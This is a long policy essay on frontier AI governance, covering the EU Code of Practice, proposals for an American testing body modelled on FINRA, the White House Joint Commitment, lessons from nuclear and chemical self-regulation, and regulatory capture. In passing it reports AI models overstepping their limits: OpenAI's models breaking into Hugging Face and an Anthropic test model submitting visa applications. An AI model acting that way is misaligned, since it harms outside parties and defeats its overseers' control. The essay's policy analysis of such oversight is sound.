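Europe's experience doesn't support the claim about speed. The AI Act took 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The first harmonised standard took 41 months. This comparison is a little unfair to the standards committee because it had to wait for lawmakers to finish. Counting from August 2024, the standard took 26 months, which is normal for ISO.

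Mueller and Yoo could also answer that they favour voluntary standards, which needn't wait for a law. But Roberts and Ziosi found that companies have been slow to adopt voluntary AI standards, and their interviewees suggested regulation as one of the main remedies. JTC 21's standards will probably have many users because the AI Act rewards companies for following them. It's hard to create that incentive without some of the delay that comes with a law.

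Their argument about borders is stronger. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 in dozens of countries, whereas the AI Act applies only to the European market. They are also right that government regulation isn't a perfect alternative, since legislators may know too little to write a good test. But private standards and regulation aren't the only options, because the EU has also tried a process that combines the two.

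### The EU's Code of Practice as a middle way

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took just over nine months to write, from the end of September 2024 to July 2025. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote several drafts in four working groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before the drafting began. Participants could comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what to change.

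Many of the drafters came from the circle around the AI safety coalitions. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the British government's only frontier AI specialist two years earlier. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another group. So was Marta Ziosi, Roberts's co-author, which gave her direct experience of writing rules outside the formal bodies she was studying.

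This arrangement was more open than a company framework and, unlike JTC 21, it named its authors. But AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the process sidelined civil society. The group and its partner LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

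Holding some meetings in private made sense because companies won't discuss security weaknesses in front of a thousand people, but that doesn't explain why companies needed privileged access on every subject. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. Lobbying may have caused this, but several chairs had worked mainly on catastrophic risks and might have made the same choice without it. Published workshop minutes would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

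About two dozen companies had signed by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta had refused, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members therefore accepted rules they had not written. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies didn't get everything they wanted, although the other five may have accepted the rules easily because the rules resembled their existing frameworks.

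### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the harmonised standard for AI. Private organisations write most American standards, and the government is one participant among many. The main federal office for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department made it the industry's main contact for testing and told it to help develop voluntary standards. CAISI evaluates models under agreements with their developers, but it can't make a company follow a standard.

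CAISI also has a national interest to defend. The Commerce Department instructed it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Büthe and Mattli would see this as an attempt to get a fragmented system to present a single position abroad. The instruction also means CAISI is not neutral when American companies and European regulators disagree about a standard.

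NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has tried to change who writes the first draft. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST staff collect ideas from anyone interested, write a preliminary text, invite comments and then offer the result to a formal standards body. This lets a small organisation influence the text at the most important stage without paying a membership fee or flying to meetings. Some of the civil society participants Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were sceptical of such schemes because commenters still have no seat on the committee that later rewrites the draft.

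## Can the largest AI companies regulate themselves?

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body with more power than CAISI. It would test the largest AI companies' models before release. Those companies would pay for it, and the federal government would oversee it. He based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

No such body existed in June, when a government export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). With no established procedure to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

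### A body under federal oversight

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose benchmarks and count any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would hand over the model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

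Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The companies would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

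Most of the money would come from industry. The essay says only that the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, but Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members. This matters because a few independent members can object to a decision but can't stop it.

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories before he published the essay. The people the plan would bind had therefore discussed it long before the public could, which probably helps explain its warm reception. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation.

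The heads of the laboratories still disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, as the aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a clear route to compulsory tests.

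### How the federal plan stalled

The White House was already considering something similar. Three days after the essay came out, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A securities regulator is an odd choice to supervise tests for biological weapons, but the legal reason for it, as Kahn explains, is that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

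The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had opposed it in public. Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against the idea, according to a summary of CNN's reporting in Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

This was the second such order to fail that year. Semafor reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve the first in May. That order would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing system. Two of the three men praised Hassabis's plan two months later. They may have preferred an industry body to whatever the government might do instead, but neither order's failure shows how much their views influenced the President.

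Small networks can evidently stop rules as well as start them. A few executives helped halt the May order before the public could comment on it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李. The three companies went ahead with their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

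The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The last two could be especially useful, because many of the promises companies have made since 2023 are worded so that the companies decide what counts as keeping them, and auditors of frontier laboratories have no recognised qualification.

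The working group discussed several people from outside the laboratories for the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The companies hadn't approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration when the list became public.

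These names suggest that the founders wanted leaders with political standing in both parties and scientific advice from people they already knew. Rice or Prabhakar would bring experience that the founding network lacks. But even a well-known chair might not be able to overrule the companies that provide the funding.

The plan had also lost several parts of Hassabis's proposal.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
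|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Board | Independent majority | Undecided |
| Testing | The body tests models itself, with federal help | The working group was debating whether the body should test at all |
| Which models | All that pass the benchmarks | Meta and many open-weight developers probably not in the first round |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, then a condition of release | No enforcement powers set out |

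Some members of the working group thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the Authority to add its own tests. They hadn't decided how the two would divide the work or who the Authority's members would be. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one.

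The detailed reports about the Authority date from September. By early December there was no public sign that it had launched or appointed anyone.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) met President Trump and signed a different promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a regulator. Amazon and Microsoft, which have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board, did not sign.

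In the document, each company promises to have an internal team to monitor its models, controls to stop them from hacking into other systems, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it "a start".

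It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. By 31 December each company should have formed its team, hired its auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold the committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). News reports differ on whether the new deadlines are binding, but none identifies a penalty for missing them.

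The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. After a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

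Even so, the Joint Commitment improves on earlier promises in one respect, because outsiders can check some of it, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

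The Dumfries House Principles, which companies signed in early December, are much harder to check. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts conferences, drafted them. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles cover matters such as human control, fairness and protection of the environment. LaCasse says in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. An auditor could hardly test whether a model respects "prudence", so the principles' value probably lies in the discussions that produced them.

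### Proposals to slow down

Employees had asked for something more specific than their employers were promising. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories far outnumber the founding network, and they include people who see the work every day. Their appeal to the government suggests that they didn't expect their employers to manage this alone.

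Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

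Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when it predicts the next one. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts text better than one with a perplexity of 10.

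Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, publishing his company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. It could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. The two companies had this useful technical argument in public, and they will need many more like it before a limit could work. A limit that only some laboratories accept would also give the others an advantage.

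The Standards Authority also isn't what all its founders ultimately want, since one of them, Amodei, is asking in his plan for a government that can overrule him.

### Stockbrokers

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis and the three companies, has far more power than anything they have built. A 1938 law let stockbrokers form an association to police themselves under the SEC, and in 2007 that association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, employs about 4,000 people and takes in more than $1 billion a year, over 300 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

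In recent years FINRA's board has had 22 seats: eleven for public governors, ten for industry, and one for the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, and firms of different sizes vote separately so that the largest can't fill all seven seats. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which gives advice on designing an equivalent for AI, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones.

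A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's documents and question its staff, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which invites public comment before approving most of them and can also change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

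American courts have treated the SEC's supervision of FINRA as a legal necessity. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on FINRA's attempt to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities. It found that FINRA probably could not put a firm out of business before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how far private bodies can use government power unsupervised. An AI authority that Congress hadn't empowered would have a different problem, because companies could leave it.

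FINRA's critics say it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made this complaint, and that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. Bennett believes some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA's largest penalty, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, included a $57 million fine, about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year.

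FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. It gained the right to label high-risk firms as "restricted", and in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. (SLCG's clients may have an interest in finding fault with brokers, but it worked from public records.)

Better evidence comes from FINRA's own database. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found new ones in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. The public database is an achievement because customers can look up a broker before investing, but it evidently hasn't stopped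 all firms from hiring offenders.

A government regulator might have done no better. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, but the SEC also failed to uncover his fraud despite detailed warnings.

### Nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident didn't directly kill anyone, but it damaged the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for months, and other operators had to make expensive changes to their own plants. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

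In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that INPO succeeded mainly because each operator knew another serious accident anywhere could close its own plants.

About every two years, INPO sends roughly 20 people, including experienced staff from other companies' plants, to a site for around two weeks. They read documents and watch the operators work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face colleagues whose own plants are at risk from that neglect. The grades can also affect what a plant pays its insurer, which the operators own together.

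Peer pressure wasn't always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's leadership bluntly that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, because operators who ignored their peers knew the regulator might step in.

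In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times a year. By the early 1990s it did so less than twice a year. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than from the regulator, which also tightened its rules after the accident, or from the operators' growing experience. But Rees's account of how inspections changed the plants makes it likely that INPO deserves some of the credit.

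Secrecy was part of the arrangement. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily from a public interest group that had asked for them. Operators speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade. Inspections can also miss serious damage. Acid ate a hole the size of a football in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and neither INPO nor the regulator caught it before workers discovered it in 2002.

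Nuclear operators could also teach one another without losing customers, an advantage AI companies lack, because most sold electricity in separate regions at prices set by state regulators. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. The commission also wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute because that group lobbies for the industry, but the companies set up their safety centre inside the Petroleum Institute.

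### Chemical companies

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American chemical industry's trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to commit to the programme's principles and to codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and informing neighbours.

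Members reported their own progress. The association didn't require outside inspections in the programme's early years, and it expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government record of the harmful chemicals that each American plant releases. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each company's pollution with what was typical for plants of the same size and type.

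Companies that joined were already dirtier than average, presumably because they had more criticism to fear. The whole industry became cleaner during the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership as cover while doing little, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

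Companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have expected trouble cutting their emissions, which weakens the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 1,867 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

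In a companion study, the same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction, which implies that the rate fell from about 4.3 to 1.3.

Both estimates depend on statistical assumptions about which companies would have joined anyway. If the estimates are right, the programme reduced explosions and spills but not routine pollution. An explosion makes the news, costs the plant's owner a great deal and embarrasses the whole industry, while slow emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Self-regulation seems to have worked where the companies themselves would have suffered from failure. The association began to require certification by outside auditors in 2005.

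### Comparing the conditions

Three industries are too few to prove a rule, but they differ in ways that are useful for judging the AI plans.

| | Shared fate | Inspection | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Weak to moderate | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| INPO | Very strong | Teams that include staff from other operators | Grades, insurance costs, pressure from peers | Nuclear regulator can close a plant |
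| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Mostly self-reporting | None in practice | Environmental regulator, with no formal role in the programme |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Uncertain | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own tests | Not set out | None |
| Joint Commitment | Uncertain | An auditor each company hires | None announced | A task force with no new rules |

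A body may not need all four. FINRA works without much sense of shared fate among its members because it can compel them. INPO has few formal penalties, but its members fear one another's mistakes. Responsible Care had neither advantage on pollution.

### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

Suppose a precaution costs a nuclear operator 10 a year and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that operator 600, so it gains only 6 from the precaution and won't take it. But if an accident would also cost each of 50 other operators 100, the precaution is worth 50 to them together, so they have a strong reason to inspect the first operator and push it to act.

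Now suppose there are five rival AI companies. An accident at a sixth would cost each of them 100 through public anger and stricter rules, but each would gain 80 by winning the sixth company's customers. Each rival loses only 20 overall, so the precaution is worth 1 to all five together. That isn't enough to cover the missing 4. (All these numbers are invented.)

Two events in 2026 suggest that the largest AI companies' fates are more closely linked than those of ordinary competitors. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which put pressure on every large laboratory, and the June order against Anthropic led OpenAI to accept restrictions too. But the companies still compete for the same customers, and a developer of open-weight models in another country may hardly suffer when an American laboratory has an accident. Harms such as fraud or discrimination, like the chemical industry's routine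 emissions, can also continue for years without threatening the company that causes them.

### Who chooses the inspector?

Under the Joint Commitment, each company hires its own auditor. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows the danger of this. Factories there had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared this arrangement with a new one for a randomly chosen group of factories. The new arrangement assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements.

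Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they inspected also cut their pollution.

Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would have more room to do so. The Standards Authority could help by assigning auditors and paying them from members' fees, instead of just certifying them. This would also fit the theory that small groups can pay for things everyone needs. The reports from September mention certification but don't say who would choose or pay the auditor.

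### What would happen to a company that failed?

The careless AI company in the example above would lose 4 by taking the precaution, so it complies only if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty is at least 4. Better inspection raises the chance of discovery but not the penalty, so even a perfect auditor would change little if a company could carry on as before after a bad report.

The Authority could create some penalties by contract. Members could agree in advance to let it publish failed audits, or each could deposit money that it would forfeit for breaking a rule. Insurers and large customers could ask for a certificate, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses INPO's grades. Stronger measures, such as an agreement to keep a model off the market, could violate antitrust law unless the government had authorised them.

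Expulsion is a weak threat while membership is voluntary. A broker that FINRA expels loses its livelihood, but a laboratory that left the Authority could keep selling its models.

### Who stands behind the body?

CAISI, the government office with the most relevant experience, has become less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. Replacing him avoided one conflict of interest, but a rule against former AI lab staff would exclude many of the people who know how to test a model.

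By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, describes how its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A company that failed the Authority's tests might then find it more useful to appeal to the White House than to fix its model.

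California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the European Commission can enforce the AI Act. Neither has a formal link to the Authority, but both could use its work, for example by treating a failed audit as grounds for an investigation. The companies would probably resist this, for the same reason the Frontier Model Forum opposes turning every shared warning into a report to the government. INPO's history suggests a compromise, in which the regulator can see the inspectors' findings but normally lets the inspectors put pressure on a plant first.

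The threat of a new law could also substitute for a regulator for a while. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and companies have already begun pitching their preferred rules. Fear of legislation helped persuade chemical companies to adopt Responsible Care after Bhopal, but it didn't make them cut their pollution faster once the programme existed.

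## When does a small group's influence become capture?

Companies that expect a new law have good reason to help write it, and the result may suit them better than it suits the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies this conclusion to technology companies.

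Stigler's reasoning resembles Olson's account of why small groups act and large ones don't. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and five companies share the money equally, each company gains $20 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying. A customer who spent even an afternoon fighting the rule would lose more than the dollar at stake. The companies can offer politicians votes and donations in return for subsidies, limits on new competitors or restrictions on rival products. Stigler found, for example, that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

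Later researchers broadened the idea. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow meaning of capture, in which a monopoly manipulates the agency that should control it, from a broad one that covers any special interest's influence over government. Companies can influence officials with threats as well as rewards. An official who hopes to join the industry may go easy on it, or may be tough on it to show her skill.

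Cultural capture can occur without a bargain. In a 2013 study of financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, know socially, or admire for their status.

Personal ties matter most for this kind of capture. A company can donate to a politician whom none of its staff has met, but officials pick up an outlook from people they know and respect. The usual safeguards also miss it. A public register of lobbyists' meetings wouldn't show that an official and a company's head of policy once shared an office and still read the same papers. Someone who moves from an AI laboratory to a government institute may feel no pressure from her old employer and still bring its ideas about which risks matter. If those ideas are correct, though, sharing them isn't capture.

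### What AI policy experts have seen

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of capture in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American civil society groups and four with European and British think tanks. The team approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

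| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials learn about AI models | 9 |
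| Status | Officials deferring to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a committee or agency | 1 |

Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also what a founding network does best. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a company document that may set the agenda for regulation, though they add that this isn't always harmful. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have the most data there, which can push out groups with a stake in the broader policy.

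Some interviews also suggest that friendships matter. One interviewee said an executive's many personal relationships were "a key input" into the company's influence. Another had stood in a circle of critics of corporate power at an AI ethics conference and asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

However, nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought financial regulators identified with banks. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of cultural capture, because hardly any officials were regulating general-purpose AI in early 2024, and people often don't notice an outlook that everyone around them shares.

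Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. The sample included no company staff, so the answers may lean towards critics of the industry. The counts also show how many interviewees thought a channel of influence was important, not how much it changed any law.

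### A test for capture

Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This definition suggests a practical test. An analyst can compare the rule with what a competent drafter with no stake in the outcome would have written, identify who gains from any difference, and then look for evidence that they caused the difference.

The test is easiest to apply when there is a draft by disinterested people. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, was about to vote on allowing plastic tubes for electrical wiring. One of its expert panels had approved the change. Steel companies, which made the competing tubes, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The steel companies said that burning plastic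 gave off poisonous fumes, but the panel had approved plastic, rejecting its proposal helped the steel companies, and the recruited votes explain the result. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the largest steel tube maker was liable under antitrust law.

AI has no panel whose judgement everyone accepts as a reference. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, so two honest drafters could easily disagree. The standards of other dangerous industries are a rough substitute. Under those standards, a company should state in numbers how much risk it accepts, but Stelling and colleagues found that almost no AI company does. SB 53 leaves that choice to each company, which benefits the companies.

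SB 53 is weaker than it might have been, and industry pressure is plausibly part of the reason, but the evidence doesn't show capture. OpenAI and Meta opposed the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but so did some academics and members of Congress. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a disinterested drafter might also have hesitated to put a number in the law.

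### Do safety rules keep small companies out?

David Sacks thinks the largest companies want strict rules because such rules would protect them. In October 2025, while he was a White House adviser, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups.

A safety law can favor large AI companies over small ones. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for staff, tests and audits. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The larger company might even profit from the law if competitors gave up and it won more than $5 million of their business. A large company's willingness to pay for safety is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, unless the rule costs it more than it costs its rivals.

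SB 53's main requirement costs the largest companies more. Because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, no company in this example would spend more than 1% of its revenue on a safety framework, and a start-up would spend nothing. StateScoop reports that a Tennessee bill on child safety and transparency uses the same figure. The White House reviewed that bill, and the sponsors responded to its feedback with amendments that narrowed the bill considerably.

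A drafter with no stake in the outcome might have included some smaller companies, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. If so, the exemption benefits start-ups and their investors rather than Google or OpenAI. That is very hard to reconcile with Sacks's explanation, at least for these laws.

His concern is more convincing for rules that depend on what a model can do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. He expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and many companies without a compliance department could build such a model.

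But the cheaper model could help someone make a virus just as well as the expensive one could. A disinterested drafter might keep the threshold and use public money, or fees from the largest companies, to pay for small companies' tests. A large company's response to this proposal would help reveal its motives, because a company that cares mainly about safety should have little objection to making compliance cheaper for its rivals.

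Ball notes that open-weight developers often can't monitor how people use a model after its release, and that anyone who has the parameters can remove its safeguards. A law that required monitoring would in effect ban open release, whatever the developer's budget, and give an advantage to companies that mainly sell access to closed models. The danger of misuse is real, so the ban alone wouldn't prove capture. A fairer rule might require the developer to show that the model can't give serious help with a weapon even after someone removes its safeguards. A developer could try to meet that standard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

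The fear that the planned Standards Authority will exclude competitors is reasonable but premature, because its membership terms were still undecided in September. If customers or officials began to require its certificate, a start-up would need approval from a body its rivals fund.

Defenders of the large companies point out that most of these companies signed the EU's Code of Practice, although it creates real work for them. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. An economist in the same study thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is a good point about new frontier laboratories, but it doesn't apply to a small company that adapts someone else's model and would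 have to pay for the same audits.

Dickinson would avoid the problem by relying on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms. These laws are probably harder to capture because no technology company wrote them for itself. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a small company couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

### Lobbying for weaker rules

An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them. The public record contains more examples of companies trying to do this than trying to raise barriers.

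In 2025 the technology industry lobbied hard for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. OpenAI and Google had argued for blocking state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a spending bill (Perrigo and Chow, 2025). That December, Sacks led a late attempt to halt state rules through the annual defence bill (Insurance Journal, 2025), but Congress left the provision out.

A disinterested drafter might well prefer one national law to fifty state laws, which would be especially expensive for small companies, but she would write the national law before cancelling the state laws. Some of the proposals in December did include a narrow set of federal standards. Cancelling state laws without a proper replacement would benefit every developer and leave anyone harmed by AI with less protection. These attempts look like capture under the first two parts of the test, except that they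 failed.

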